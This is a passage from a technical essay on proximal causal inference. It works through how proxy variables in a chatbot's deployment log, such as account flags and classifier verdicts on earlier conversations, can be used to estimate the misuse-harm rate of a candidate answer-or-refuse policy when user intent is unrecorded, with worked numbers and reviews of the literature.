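\mathbb{E}[Y(a)]&=\mathbb{E}[m(U,X,a)] &&\text{(no other confounding, consistency, overlap)}\\
&=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[h(W,a,X)\mid U,X]\big] &&\text{(completeness, as above)}\\
&=\mathbb{E}[h(W,a,X)]
\end{aligned}$$

Intent has dropped out. The last line is an average over all the traffic, so the log must contain $W$ for refused users too.

In the running example, one million conversations produce these figures for full answers:

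| | Full answers | Harms | Harms per 10,000 | Share with $W=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $Z=1$ | 90,500 | 78.9 | 8.72 | 10.928% |
| $Z=0$ | 802,500 | 110.2 | 1.37 | 10.045% |

Each row gives one equation for the two unknown values of the bridge:

$$\begin{aligned}
0.10928\,h(1)+0.89072\,h(0)&=0.000872\\
0.10045\,h(1)+0.89955\,h(0)&=0.000137
\end{aligned}$$

Without rounding, the solution is $h(0)=-0.008217$ and $h(1)=0.074950$. Since 10.6% of all users have $W=1$, the harm rate is $0.106\times0.074950-0.894\times0.008217$, or 6.0 per 10,000. This is the candidate's true rate, although the log doesn't record anyone's intent. But the calculation uses exact expected counts. Sampling noise in a real log would greatly affect the estimate because the two equations are nearly identical.

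### Why a bridge can be negative

The value $h(0)$ is one of two scores chosen so that the average score for each intent equals the true probability of harm for that intent. It can be −0.8% because it is not itself the probability of harm for users with $W=0$. Among users without harmful intent, 10% have $W=1$ and get a score of 0.0750, which contributes 0.0075 to the group's average. The true harm probability for this group is 0.0001, so the other 90% must get a negative score to cancel the excess. Among users with harmful intent, 70% get the high score and 30% the negative one, which averages to 0.05. With a perfect proxy, the scores would be 0.05 and 0.0001.

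An analyst who sets the negative score to zero gets a harm rate of 79 per 10,000, which is 13 times too high. Ruling out negative scores in the model itself is no safer. Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues suggest that a model of the bridge for a yes-or-no outcome may need a logistic or similar function to keep the predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. That would also keep $h$ itself between 0 and 1, but no function within that range is a bridge in this example. If neither score could be negative, $h(1)$ could be at most 0.001 without overstating the harm from ordinary users, and the average score for users with harmful intent could then be at most 0.0007.

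### The harm rate from the treatment bridge

Cui and colleagues start from reweighting. In place of the inverse probability for each intent, which the analyst can't calculate, they use a treatment bridge $q(Z,a,X)$ that solves

$$\mathbb{E}[q(Z,a,X)\mid W,A=a,X]=\frac{1}{P(A=a\mid W,X)}$$

The proof mirrors the one for $h$, with $Z$ and $W$ trading places. Bayes' rule and the validity of $W$ allow the analyst to write the right side as an average over intents:

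$$\frac{1}{P(a\mid w,x)}=\sum_u\frac{P(u\mid w,a,x)}{P(a\mid u,x)}$$

The validity of $W$ also turns the left side of the bridge equation into an average over the same intents:

$$\mathbb{E}[q(Z,a,x)\mid w,a,x]=\sum_u\mathbb{E}[q(Z,a,x)\mid u,a,x]\,P(u\mid w,a,x)$$

The two sums agree for every $w$. The completeness condition needed here is about $W$: it must vary enough with intent that no difference between intents cancels out at every value of $W$. Then $\mathbb{E}[q(Z,a,x)\mid u,a,x]=1/P(a\mid u,x)$, so for each intent the weights average to the correct inverse probability. Writing $\mathbf 1\{A=a\}$ for a factor that is 1 if the response type was $a$ and 0 otherwise,

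$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[\mathbf 1\{A=a\}\,q(Z,a,X)\,Y]
&=\mathbb{E}\big[P(a\mid U,X)\,\mathbb{E}[q(Z,a,X)\mid U,a,X]\,m(U,X,a)\big] &&\text{(valid }Z)\\
&=\mathbb{E}[m(U,X,a)] &&\text{(completeness of }W)\\
&=\mathbb{E}[Y(a)] &&\text{(no other confounding, consistency, overlap)}
\end{aligned}$$

The old policy fully answered 85.4% of users with $W=1$ and 89.8% of those with $W=0$, and the inverses of these rates are 1.171 and 1.114. Solving the two equations gives $q(0)=0.46$ and $q(1)=6.94$. Multiplying the 78.9 harms with $Z=1$ by $q(1)$ gives 548, and multiplying the 110.2 with $Z=0$ by $q(0)$ gives 51. The total is 599 per million, or 6.0 per 10,000 again.

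These weights aren't inverse probabilities either, since an inverse probability can't be less than 1. If $Z$ were 1 for only 40% of users with harmful intent, $q(0)$ would be −0.19, and each harm with $Z=0$ would lower the estimate.

### Combining the bridges, and other policies

Cui and colleagues combine the two bridges in a doubly robust formula for comparing two treatments. Kallus, Mao and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Inference Under Unmeasured Confounding With Negative Controls*, give a version that covers any policy whose choices depend on the recorded context:

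$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\pi(A\mid X)\,q(Z,A,X)\big\{Y-h(W,A,X)\big\}+\sum_a\pi(a\mid X)\,h(W,a,X)\Big]$$

This has the same form as the earlier doubly robust estimator, with $h$ in place of the regression and $q$ in place of the inverse probability. For a candidate that fully answers everyone, the estimator simplifies to the average of $A\,q(Z)\{Y-h(W)\}+h(W)$, where $h$ and $q$ are the bridges for full answers.

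If the analyst gets $q$ right but uses the constant 2.1 per 10,000 for $h$, the formula returns 6.0, because the weights $A\,q(Z)$ average to exactly 1 over all traffic and the constant cancels. It also returns 6.0 if $h$ is right but every full answer gets the naive weight of 1.12, because the errors $Y-h(W)$ sum to zero among full answers. With both mistakes, it returns 2.1. The formula therefore protects against one badly fitted bridge but not against invalid proxies, because both bridges rely on the same $Z$ and $W$.

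Many realistic candidates would respond to more than $X$. For example, if $Z$ is a recorded flag, the developer might want to refuse everyone who has it. Schott shows that the outcome bridge can handle a policy that uses $Z$, under somewhat stronger premises, including that the response doesn't affect $Z$. The analyst adds up $h(W)$ over the users who would get full answers. In the running example, refusing everyone with $Z=1$ would lower the harm rate from 6.0 to 2.4 per 10,000. By a similar argument, the treatment bridge can handle a policy that uses $W$, and Schott derives extended bridges for policies that use both. *Proximal Causal Inference for Modified Treatment Policies* (2025) covers candidates defined as changes to what the old system did, such as making each answer a little shorter. None of these results is enough for a candidate that keeps using risk signals missing from the log.

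### How many kinds of intent the proxies can handle

With a finite number of intents, completeness requires $Z$ to have at least as many values as there are intents, and the distributions of $Z$ for the different intents to be linearly independent. Two binary proxies are therefore enough for the running example, which treats intent as either harmful or not, but real users' purposes are more varied.

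Suppose a tenth of all users are locksmiths. They are as harmless as the other ordinary users and get full answers as often, but they know more about locks, so $Z$ and $W$ each equal 1 for 30% of them instead of 10%. The candidate's true harm rate is still 6.0 per 10,000, but solving the two equations now gives 2.8. Much of the association between $Z$ and $W$ now comes from locksmiths and has nothing to do with harm, so the method underestimates how much more dangerous the users with $W=1$ are. Getting a solution doesn't show that the estimate is right, since two equations in two unknowns almost always have one.

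Kallus and colleagues prove that, in general, solving both recorded-data equations doesn't guarantee that the answer is right. But they also show that the method can work without completeness if a true outcome bridge exists, meaning one that is correct for every intent, and the recorded-data equation for $q$ has a solution. If $W$ equalled 1 for 10% of locksmiths, as it does for other ordinary users, the original $h$ would be correct for all three groups. The estimate would again be 6.0, even though a binary $Z$ can't distinguish three kinds of user.

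Proxies with more values make it more likely that a bridge exists. They can also allow several solutions, but under the premises every solution gives the same harm rate. The analyst can check whether $Z$ and $W$ are associated among full answers, but can't count the hidden intents. Guo, Ogburn and Shpitser (2025), in *Comparing Two Proxy Methods for Causal Identification*, note that completeness is in general unverifiable, and that when $Z$ has more dimensions than $U$, any distribution that violates completeness has distributions arbitrarily close to it that satisfy it. Cui and colleagues take a similar result as a reason to think completeness commonly holds. This gives limited reassurance when the log is finite, because completeness that only just holds causes nearly as much trouble as completeness that fails.

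### Z as an instrument for W

With binary proxies, subtracting one bridge equation from the other gives a simple formula for the difference between the two scores:

$$h(1)-h(0)=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,Z\mid A=1)}{\operatorname{Cov}(W,Z\mid A=1)}$$

Among full answers, moving from $Z=0$ to $Z=1$ raises the harm rate by 7.35 per 10,000 and the share with $W=1$ by 0.883 percentage points. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.0832.

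This ratio is an instrumental variable estimate. An instrument usually shifts a treatment and is unrelated to the hidden causes of the outcome. Here, $Z$ is an instrument for $W$, not for the response type. $W$ is a noisy measurement of intent, and most users with $W=1$ have no harmful intent. Regressing harm directly on $W$ among full answers therefore gives a slope of 0.00073, about 113 times too small. Using only the part of $W$ that $Z$ predicts removes the effect of this noise. Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues point out that standard software for two-stage least squares can do the calculation when the bridge is linear. The software first predicts $W$ from $Z$ and the response type, then regresses harm on the prediction and the response type. With a binary $W$ and a single context, fitting full answers separately allows for any bridge.

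The ratio also makes the whole correction easy to follow:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y(1)]=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid A=1]+\big\{P(W=1)-P(W=1\mid A=1)\big\}\times\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,Z\mid A=1)}{\operatorname{Cov}(W,Z\mid A=1)}$$

Users with $W=1$ make up 10.60% of the traffic but only 10.13% of the full answers. Multiplying this shortfall of 0.47 points by 0.0832 gives 3.9 per 10,000, exactly the amount by which the naive estimate of 2.1 was too low. The shortfall in $W$ measures how unrepresentative the full answers are, and $Z$ makes it possible to estimate the factor, 0.0832, that converts a difference in $W$ into a difference in harm. Shi and colleagues describe older methods that use $W$ alone and assume this factor is one, as if the hidden cause affected $W$ and $Y$ equally. The correction would then be 47 per 10,000, which is 12 times too large.

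An instrument for the response type must affect which response users get and be unrelated to their intent, whereas a proxy $Z$ need not affect the response and is usually useful because it is related to intent. Neither may affect harm except through the response. Suppose a coin flip assigns each user to a strict or a lax safeguard. The strict one fully answers 10% of users with harmful intent and 85% of the others, and the lax one fully answers 30% and 95%. The coin is a true instrument, but it can also serve as $Z$. Users with harmful intent make up 0.12% of the full answers under the strict safeguard and 0.32% under the lax one, so among full answers the coin carries some information about intent.

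Estimating an average effect with an instrument usually requires a further assumption, for example that the instrument moves everyone's treatment in the same direction. Miao and Tchetgen Tchetgen show that, in a linear model where the treatment has the same effect on everyone, an estimator that uses both $Z$ and $W$ is correct if either the bridge is right or $Z$ is a true instrument. A developer worried about misuse can't count on a true instrument to make the estimator correct when the bridge is wrong, because the effect differs between users. In the running example, a full answer is 500 times as dangerous in the hands of some users as in those of others.

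### Recovering the hidden variable instead

The older approach of Kuroki and Pearl reconstructs the hidden variable's distribution. Collect the conditional probabilities for $W$ and $Z$ among full answers into matrices. If $W$, $Z$ and harm are all unrelated to one another within each intent, then

$$P(Y{=}1,W\mid Z,A{=}1)\;P(W\mid Z,A{=}1)^{-1}=P(W\mid U)\,D\,P(W\mid U)^{-1}$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix of the harm probabilities for each intent. The left side contains only recorded quantities. Its eigenvalues are the harm probabilities, and its eigenvectors, scaled to sum to 1, are the distributions of $W$ for each intent. In the running example, the eigenvalues are 0.05 and 0.0001, and $W$ turns out to equal 1 for 70% of one group and 10% of the other. Because 10.6% of all users have $W=1$, the first group must be 1% of the traffic. The method doesn't label either group as harmful,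 but the average harm rate is the same whichever label each gets.

Kuroki and Pearl's decomposition estimates how common harmful intent is and how accurate each proxy is, which a bridge does not. But it assumes more. Unlike the bridge method, it doesn't allow $W$ to affect harm directly, as $W$ might if it recorded whether a user already owned burglary tools. It also requires every intent to have a different harm probability, so it couldn't separate locksmiths from equally harmless hobbyists, even with proxies that had more values. Guo and colleagues show that the bridge method can handle every case that Kuroki and Pearl's conditions cover when all variables are discrete and both methods make the same independence assumptions.

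A more general form of decomposition, based on a theorem by Kruskal, can sometimes work when one proxy has fewer values than there are intents, if the other proxy and the outcome have enough variety to compensate. Guo and colleagues find that this version and the bridge method each work in some cases where the other fails. But a yes-or-no harm label has too little variety to compensate, so Kruskal's condition requires both proxies to distinguish every intent and every intent to have its own harm probability, which is again more than the bridge method needs. Decomposition also leaves fewer harms in each group. It divides the 189 logged harms among four combinations of $Z$ and $W$, two of which contain only about 29 each, while the outcome bridge needs only the split by $Z$, into 79 and 110.

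## What in a deployment log could serve as a proxy

The running example assumed that the log contains a valid $Z$ and a valid $W$. Real logs contain many signs of intent, but some may not be valid proxies because the old system acted on them or because they appeared only after it had responded.

$Z$ may be directly linked to the response but not to harm, and $W$ may be directly linked to harm but not to the response or to $Z$.

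### Account flags

Suppose the log records the risk flag from the earlier example, which the old policy acted on. Using the flag as $Z$, alongside the usual $W$, gives the correct estimate of 6.0 harms per 10,000, but using it as $W$, alongside the usual $Z$, gives 29. Flagged users make up 3.4% of the traffic but only 0.5% of the full answers, largely because the system refused them for having the flag. The calculation treats the whole gap as a sign that dangerous users are missing from the full answers.

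If the flag was the only reason the old policy treated users differently, the analyst doesn't need proxies, because reweighting by the flag gives the right answer. The flag is useful as $Z$ when the system also relied on signals that the log omits. Even then, it fails as $Z$ if it triggers investigations that prevent some harms, because flagged users would then cause less harm than unflagged users with the same intent who got the same response.

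### Later messages, abuse reports and sign-up data

The user's next message cannot serve as $W$ because it depends on the response. Suppose $W$ records whether a classifier flags that message, and a refusal raises the chance of a flag for ordinary users from 10% to 20%, perhaps because they rephrase the request more insistently. The estimate then rises to 14 per 10,000.

The premises allow the response to affect $Z$, as it does in the model that *Bias Formulas for Violations of Proximal Identification Assumptions* analyses (Cobzaru, Welsch and colleagues, 2022). But the user's next message could be $Z$ only if it revealed what the user wanted and nothing about how well the answer served them. A message thanking the model because the lock is now open fails this condition, because it shows that the instructions worked, which predicts harm even among users with the same intent.

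An abuse report filed against the account after the request usually can't serve as either $W$ or $Z$. If a full answer leads to a burglary and the victim reports it, the response has affected the report, so the report can't be $W$. It also predicts the harm directly, so it can't be $Z$. Counting only reports of unrelated misconduct doesn't fully solve this, because a user whom the company bans after the burglary can't then misbehave in other ways. Reports from before the request avoid these problems, but the old system probably acted on them, so they can serve only as $Z$.

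Sign-up data, such as country, payment method and type of email address, also predate the response. They can't serve as $W$ if the system's risk score used them. Two sign-up fields make a poor pair of proxies, because people who value privacy may use both a prepaid card and a disposable email address, whatever their intent. Such fields usually work better in the recorded context $X$, because the proxies then need to be independent only among users with the same intent and similar accounts.

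### Extracting proxies from text

Chen, Bhattacharya and Keith (2024), in *Proximal Causal Inference with Text Data*, proposed getting both proxies from text. In their main example, a researcher compares two kinds of stroke drug using hospital records that omit whether patients had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that affects both the choice of drug and the recovery. The clinical notes may contain hints of it. One language model reads one note and guesses whether the patient has the condition, and a second model does the same with a different note. The two guesses become $W$ and $Z$. Nobody has to label any examples. The paper describes four pitfalls:

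- Treating one guess as if it were the true condition. This generally leaves some bias unless the guess is always right.
- Using text written after the treatment for both proxies. The treatment and its outcome may have influenced what the text contains.
- Drawing both guesses from the same text. Anything odd about that text can push both guesses in the same direction, so they are related even among patients with the same condition.
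- Using the same model for both guesses. In theory this is harmless if only the condition and the recorded covariates connect the two texts, but it increased the bias in tests on real notes. Chen and colleagues suspect that the model relied on its training and gave similar answers whatever the note contained.

The first test of the method used simulated data, with a few random numbers standing in for each text. The true effect of the treatment was 1.3. With one model and a separate text for each proxy, the estimate was 1.304, a bias of 0.004. With one model and the same text for both proxies, the estimate was 1.430, a bias of 0.130, and the 95% interval of 1.405 to 1.495 did not contain the true effect. With two models, the bias was 0.043 for separate texts and 0.107 for the same text. This was an easy test, since one of the models had been trained on examples labelled with the hidden cause.

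The second test used real notes and diagnoses from MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care patients. The researchers hid one diagnosis at a time and simulated the treatment and outcome, so they knew the true effect. Two openly available language models, Flan-T5 XXL and OLMo-7B-Instruct, guessed the diagnosis from different kinds of notes. For heart failure, guesses from heart-scan reports and nursing notes gave an estimate with little bias. For coronary artery disease, guesses from heart-scan and radiology reports also gave an estimate with little bias, but guesses from radiology reports and nursing notes gave a biased one. Some of those patients had other illnesses, such as lung cancer, that affected both kinds of notes and that the analysis left out. For high blood pressure, the guesses were right only about half the time, and always guessing the more common answer would have been more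 accurate.

### Two classifiers on one prompt

A developer could easily fall into the third pitfall by running two harm classifiers on the same prompt and using their outputs as $Z$ and $W$. This is a worse problem for hidden intent than in the hospital example. If the analyst adjusts for the full prompt, the classifiers add no information, because their outputs depend only on the prompt. Without that adjustment, the two outputs are linked through the prompt itself.

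When harmful intent is rare, even a slight dependence between the proxies among ordinary users matters. In the running example, each proxy is 1 for 10% of ordinary users, so if the proxies are independent, both are 1 for 1.0% of them. If shared quirks raise that to 1.1%, the estimate drops from 6.0 to 3.8 per 10,000. Among full answers, only about one user in 450 has harmful intent, so intent creates only a tiny association between $Z$ and $W$, and a few shared false alarms can outweigh it. The odds ratio between the proxies among ordinary users (the odds that $W=1$ when $Z=1$, divided by the odds when $Z=0$) would be 1.13, compared with 1 if they were unrelated. For the two successful pairs of clinical notes, Chen and colleagues found odds ratios of 1.09 and 1.16 among patients with the same true diagnosis, but this did little damage because the hidden conditions were common.

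*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) combines at least three imperfect AI labels of the same item and uses how often they agree to estimate how often each is wrong. The method assumes that the labels' errors are independent among items with the same true label and the same observed text features. Egami and Shin include these features, which can include a detailed numerical summary of the text, because language models' errors are correlated even among items with the same true label. The assumption can be partly tested when there are more than three labels.

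Using several classifiers makes sense when the true label is a fact about the text, such as whether a post accuses an official of corruption. But two people with opposite intentions can send the same prompt. The classifiers could help establish whether the prompt looks suspicious, which the analyst can already judge from the log, but they can't show which person is dangerous.

### A pair that might pass

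Evidence about the person must come from something other than the current prompt. Chen and colleagues suggest that, outside medicine, the separate texts could be different social media posts by the same person. For a chatbot, the equivalent is an earlier conversation with the same person.

One pair that might work has a recorded account flag as $Z$ and, as $W$, the verdict of a new classifier that the analyst runs on an old, unrelated conversation. Chen and colleagues show that one text may influence the treatment as long as the other is older than the treatment and did not influence it. The pair needs several conditions:

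- The old system must not have acted on the old conversation in any way, including through memory, safety summaries or a risk score.
- The flag must come from different material, such as login patterns. Otherwise the same odd conversation could set off both proxies.
- The analyst must account for traits other than intent that affect both. A security researcher may have an unusual login pattern and a history of alarming questions.
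- The flag must not have led to investigations or other measures that prevented harm.
- The log must contain both proxies for everyone in the analysis, including users who were refused.

The last condition excludes new accounts because they have no earlier conversations. The estimate would then apply only to established users, and someone planning a crime may well prefer a new account.

Choosing which old conversation to use as a proxy involves a tradeoff. A burglar's old request for a soup recipe gives almost no evidence about burglary. An old question about alarms is more informative, but locksmiths ask about alarms too. In an earlier version of the example, a group of harmless locksmiths pulled the estimate down to 2.8.

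The condition about the old system is probably the hardest to meet, because the safety team has good reason to use any helpful evidence of bad intent in a conversation. A company could withhold part of each user's history from its safety systems, but those systems would then miss some dangerous users.

### The odds-ratio check

No test on the log can confirm all the premises, so Chen and colleagues propose a check for serious violations. The analyst estimates the odds ratio between $Z$ and $W$, adjusting for recorded covariates, and proceeds only if the whole 95% interval lies above 1 and below a chosen limit. An odds ratio of 1 suggests that at least one proxy carries no information about the hidden cause. A very high odds ratio suggests that something besides the hidden cause connects the two proxies.

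With a limit of 2, the check worked well in the paper's tests. In the simulated data, the intervals for the odds ratio lay between 1.35 and 1.94 when the two guesses came from separate texts, while the odds ratio was about 8 or far higher when both came from the same text. In the clinical data, the two pairs that passed gave good estimates. But none of these conditions was rare. The hidden cause was present in 48% of the simulated patients, and the clinical conditions affected about 22% to 46% of patients.

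When harmful intent is rare, an odds ratio limit of 2 can reject good proxies. The usual proxies in the running example are 1 for 70% of users with harmful intent and 10% of the others. Their odds ratio is about 1.4, so they pass. Suppose instead that each proxy detects only 30% of users with harmful intent but wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. These proxies are equally valid, and with exact counts they also give 6.0 per 10,000. Their estimate would be less noisy because they raise far fewer false alarms, but their odds ratio is about 94, so the check would reject them.

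The odds ratio is so high because three quarters of the users with either flag have harmful intent, compared with 1% of all users. $W$ flags 23% of the users whom $Z$ flags, but only 0.3% of the rest. If half of all users had harmful intent, equally accurate flags would have an odds ratio of only 3, because many unflagged users would have harmful intent too. For the 70% and 10% proxies, the same increase in harmful intent would raise the odds ratio from 1.4 to 5. A sensible limit therefore depends on how common harmful intent is and how accurate the proxies are. The analyst knows neither, but a sample of thoroughly investigated accounts might give a plausible range for both.

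Bad proxies can also pass the check. In the table, the two usual proxies are each as accurate as before, but the share of ordinary users for whom both equal 1 varies.

| Ordinary users with $Z=1$ and $W=1$ | Odds ratio, all users | Limit of 2 | Estimate per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90% | 1.30 | pass | −14.0 |
| 0.95% | 1.37 | pass | 12.3 |
| 1.00% (valid) | 1.43 | pass | 6.0 |
| 1.10% | 1.56 | pass | 3.8 |
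| 1.40% | 1.99 | pass | 2.8 |
| 2.00% | 3.04 | reject | 2.4 |

An analyst would notice a negative harm rate, but the other wrong estimates look plausible. The table ignores sampling error, so the 1.40% pair would pass only in an enormous log. The check also uses data from all users, but the outcome bridge for full answers depends on the association among full answers, where the valid pair's odds ratio is only 1.1.

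### How wrong an invalid proxy can make the estimate

The pattern in the table follows from the formula for the correction, which divides by the covariance of $W$ and $Z$ among full answers. Write $k$ for the part of that covariance due to intent and $c$ for the part due to anything else. Then

$$\text{estimated correction}=\text{true correction}\times\frac{k}{k+c}$$

In the running example, $k$ is only 0.0008. If $c$ is positive, the correction is too small, but the estimate still falls between the unadjusted 2.1 and the true 6.0. If $c$ is negative, the correction is too large, and it grows without limit as $c$ approaches $-k$. When $c$ is below $-k$, the correction has the wrong sign.

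Cobzaru and colleagues find the same pattern in a linear model where a second hidden cause affects both proxies but neither the treatment nor the outcome. If the treatment has the same effect on everyone and both hidden causes push the association between the proxies in the same direction, the proximal estimate is always closer to the truth than the unadjusted one. If they push in opposite directions, it can be arbitrarily worse. They tentatively advise choosing proxies that are positively associated with each other. That isn't enough in the 0.95% row, where the proxies are positively associated both overall and among full answers, but the estimate of 12.3 is further from the truth than the unadjusted 2.1.

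Negative dependence could easily arise. If a company's second detection system skips accounts the first has already flagged, fewer users will have both flags than chance would predict.

Cobzaru and colleagues also consider a hidden cause of both treatment and outcome that neither proxy reflects. The proximal method can't remove the bias from this cause, and removing only the bias from causes the proxies do reflect may make the estimate less accurate. For example, suppose the old system gave more full answers to technically skilled users, who are also better at using them to do harm. That would push the unadjusted estimate up, while the refusals to suspicious users push it down. Adjusting with proxies that reflect only intent would remove the downward bias and leave the upward one.

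### Finding or tolerating invalid proxies

With more than two candidates, an analyst can compare them with one another. Kummerfeld, Lim and Shi (2022), in *Data-driven Automated Negative Control Estimation (DANCE)*, test candidates in groups of three. If only a single hidden cause connects proxies $a$, $b$ and $c$ with one another and with the response type $A$, then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(a,b)\operatorname{Cov}(c,A)=\operatorname{Cov}(a,c)\operatorname{Cov}(b,A)$$

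If $a$ and $b$ share errors, only the left side changes. This test doesn't depend on the number of harms, so it can use the whole log. Suppose the running example had a third proxy as accurate as the others, and $a$ and $b$ were both 1 for 1.1% of ordinary users instead of 1.0%. With a million conversations, the two sides would differ by more than four standard errors, a violation that the odds-ratio check would miss.

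However, the test applies only to proxies that are unrelated to both the response and the harm among users with the same intent, which rules out a flag that the old system acted on. It also assumes only one hidden cause. If all three proxies came from classifiers that shared the same errors to the same degree, both sides would change equally, and the proxies would pass.

Other methods allow some candidates to be invalid. *Adaptive Proximal Causal Inference with Some Invalid Proxies* (Rakshit, Shi and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2023) starts with one valid $W$ and several candidates for $Z$, some of which may affect the outcome directly. Each candidate gives an estimate of the factor that converts a difference in $W$ into a difference in the outcome, which is 0.0832 in the running example. The valid candidates' estimates agree in a large sample, so the median estimate is correct if more than half of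 the candidates are valid. A form of regression called the adaptive LASSO then identifies the invalid candidates, and the final analysis treats them as ordinary covariates. If there are several candidates for $W$ and their validity is also in doubt, the analyst repeats the procedure with each and takes the median result, which requires more than half of the candidates for $W$ to be valid too.

Rakshit and colleagues assume a linear model in which the treatment has the same effect on everyone. That assumption is badly wrong in the running example. A majority rule also gives little protection if most candidates come from the same account history and share its flaws.

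*Fortified Proximal Causal Inference with Many Invalid Proxies* (Yu, Shi and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2025) requires neither the linear model nor a majority of valid candidates. The analyst assumes that at least $\gamma$ of the $K$ candidates for $Z$ are valid, without knowing which, and $\gamma$ can be as low as one. The method builds its equations only from combinations of the proxies and the treatment that average to zero given any set of candidates that might be invalid. With two candidates and $\gamma=1$, for example, a combination must average to zero given either candidate alone. This restriction discards some of the information in the data, which is already limited when the intent is rare.

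The analyst can repeat the calculation with different values of $\gamma$. The result should stay the same as long as $\gamma$ is no higher than the true number of valid candidates, so a sudden change at $\gamma=3$ would suggest that only two are valid.

Yu and colleagues still assume that $W$ is valid. They argue that valid harm-side proxies are often easier to find, because researchers can use the same outcome measured before treatment, such as hospital admissions for flu before the flu season. The equivalent for a chatbot would be an earlier confirmed harm by the same user. But a company that confirms such a harm will usually restrict the account, so the proxy will have influenced the response. This may make $W$ the harder of the two proxies to find in AI logs.

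### Conversations of many turns

Over a long conversation, a user's aims can change, and each turn may give a new hint of them. In *Proximal Reinforcement Learning*, Bennett and Kallus (2021) use hints like these as proxies at each step. They assume a hidden state $S_t$, such as a patient's true condition at time $t$, and an imperfect observation of it, $O_t$. The old policy responded to the hidden state, but the log contains only the observations. The paper gives three ways of choosing the proxies:

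| $Z_t$ | $W_t$ | What the candidate policy may use |
|---|---|---|
| The previous observation, action and outcome | The current observation | The current observation only |
| An observation from $k$ steps ago | The current observation | The latest $k$ steps |
| One part of the current observation | Another part, independent of it given the state | Everything except the parts used as $Z$ |

A larger $k$ allows a candidate with a longer memory, but the proxies are then further apart in time and probably more weakly related.

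If the observations are the user's messages, none of these choices works for a chatbot. The method requires $W_t$ to be independent of the old policy's action given the hidden state. That is plausible when a doctor acts on an examination of the patient and the log contains only an imperfect chart, but a chatbot responds to the message itself, so the messages belong in the recorded context. The log would then need two other signs of intent at every turn, and the old system must not have used the one that serves as $W_t$.

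If such proxies exist, the method solves a pair of bridges, $q_t$ and $h_t$, for every turn. Let $E_t$ be the response type that the candidate would choose at turn $t$, $R_t$ the harm arising from that turn, and $H$ the number of turns. Each conversation carries a weight

$$\eta_t=\prod_{s<t}q_s(Z_s,A_s)\,\mathbf 1\{A_s=E_s\}$$

which becomes zero once the old model does something that the candidate would not. The expected total harm is then

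$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}\Big[\eta_{t+1}R_t+\eta_t\Big\{\sum_a h_t(W_t,a)-h_t(W_t,A_t)\,q_t(Z_t,A_t)\Big\}\Big]$$

This is the earlier doubly robust formula applied turn by turn. The outcome bridge $h_t$ now stands in for all harm from turn $t$ onwards.

Bennett and Kallus tested the method on a simulator of sepsis treatment with three steps. They hid whether patients had diabetes by recording "no" for a random quarter of them. In each of 50 runs, they estimated the value of a new policy from 10,000 simulated patients. The new policy was worse than the old one, with a true value of −2.28 compared with −1.80. A standard method that treated the records as accurate estimated the new policy's value at −1.26 on average and wrongly ranked it above the old one every time.

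With the best of 81 settings, the proximal method gave −2.37 on average and ranked the policies correctly 82% of the time. But its standard deviation was 0.60, larger than the difference between the policies, and picking the best setting required knowing the true answer. A more practical rule was to run all 81 settings, discard estimates outside the range of possible rewards, and take the median of the rest. This gave −2.46 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.18 and the correct ranking every time. The filter would help much less with a rare harm, because it would keep any estimated rate between 0 and 1, even one a hundred times too high.

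Errors also build up as conversations get longer. The method estimates the treatment bridges from the first turn to the last, then the outcome bridges from the last to the first, and each step relies on earlier estimates. Bennett and Kallus warn that this may cause "cascading errors" and suggest solving all the equations together. They expect the variance to grow roughly with the square of the number of turns if the bridges stay about the same size, and faster if later equations are harder to solve.

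Even the first of these forecasts looks optimistic for a chatbot. It relies on a bound that contains the product of the largest weights at every turn, which grows exponentially with the number of turns if those weights stay above one. If every turn had the treatment bridge from the running example and the turns were independent, the effective sample size would be 22% of the log after one turn, 1.1% after three and 0.05% after five. A million five-turn conversations would then have an effective sample size of about 500.

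A simpler option is to define $A$ as the response to the first sensitive request and count everything that follows as part of the outcome. This needs only one pair of proxies, but the estimate assumes the candidate would handle the rest of the conversation as the old model did.

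## Ill-posedness: how small errors in the data become large errors in the bridge

Even when both proxies are valid, solving the bridge equation can turn small errors in the log into large errors in the bridge. In the running example, users with $Z=1$ received 90,500 full answers, with 8.7 harms per 10,000. Nine more harms would raise that rate by 1 per 10,000, but would raise the score $h(1)$ from 0.075 to 0.085, a change of 102 per 10,000.

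Mathematicians call such a problem ill-posed, meaning that it fails at least one of Jacques Hadamard's three conditions: a solution exists, it is unique, and it changes continuously with the data. *Source Condition Double Robust Inference on Functionals of Inverse Problems* (Bennett, Newey and colleagues, 2023) lists all three as possible failures for the family of equations that includes the bridge equation.

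### No solution, or too many

For full answers in a single context, let

$$(Th)(z)=\mathbb{E}[h(W)\mid Z=z,A=1],\qquad r(z)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid Z=z,A=1]$$

The bridge equation is then $Th=r$, the form that Ghassami, Robins and Rotnitzky (2025) use in *Debiased Ill-Posed Regression*. $T$ is an operator, meaning it turns one function into another. It takes a score for each value of $W$ and returns the average score for each value of $Z$. The analyst can estimate $T$ and $r$ from the log, but has to undo the averaging to find $h$.

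Sometimes no function $h$ satisfies the equation. In the earlier version of the example with harmless locksmiths, no true bridge exists, because two scores can't match three kinds of user, but the equations still had a solution when $Z$ was binary. Suppose instead that $Z$ has three values: no sign, a sign of a trade and a sign of risk. In that order, their shares are 90%, 5% and 5% for ordinary users, 65%, 30% and 5% for locksmiths, and 30%, 10% and 60% for users with harmful intent.

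| $Z$ | Harms per 10,000 full answers | Share with $W=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| No sign | 1.4 | 11.5% |
| Sign of a trade | 2.5 | 18.2% |
| Sign of risk | 14.1 | 13.5% |

With only two scores, the average of $h$ must be a linear function of the share of users with $W=1$. No line fits these three rows, because the group with the highest share doesn't have the most harm. In a large log, this would be evidence that a premise is false, but in a small one, sampling error would keep the rows from fitting a line even if a bridge existed.

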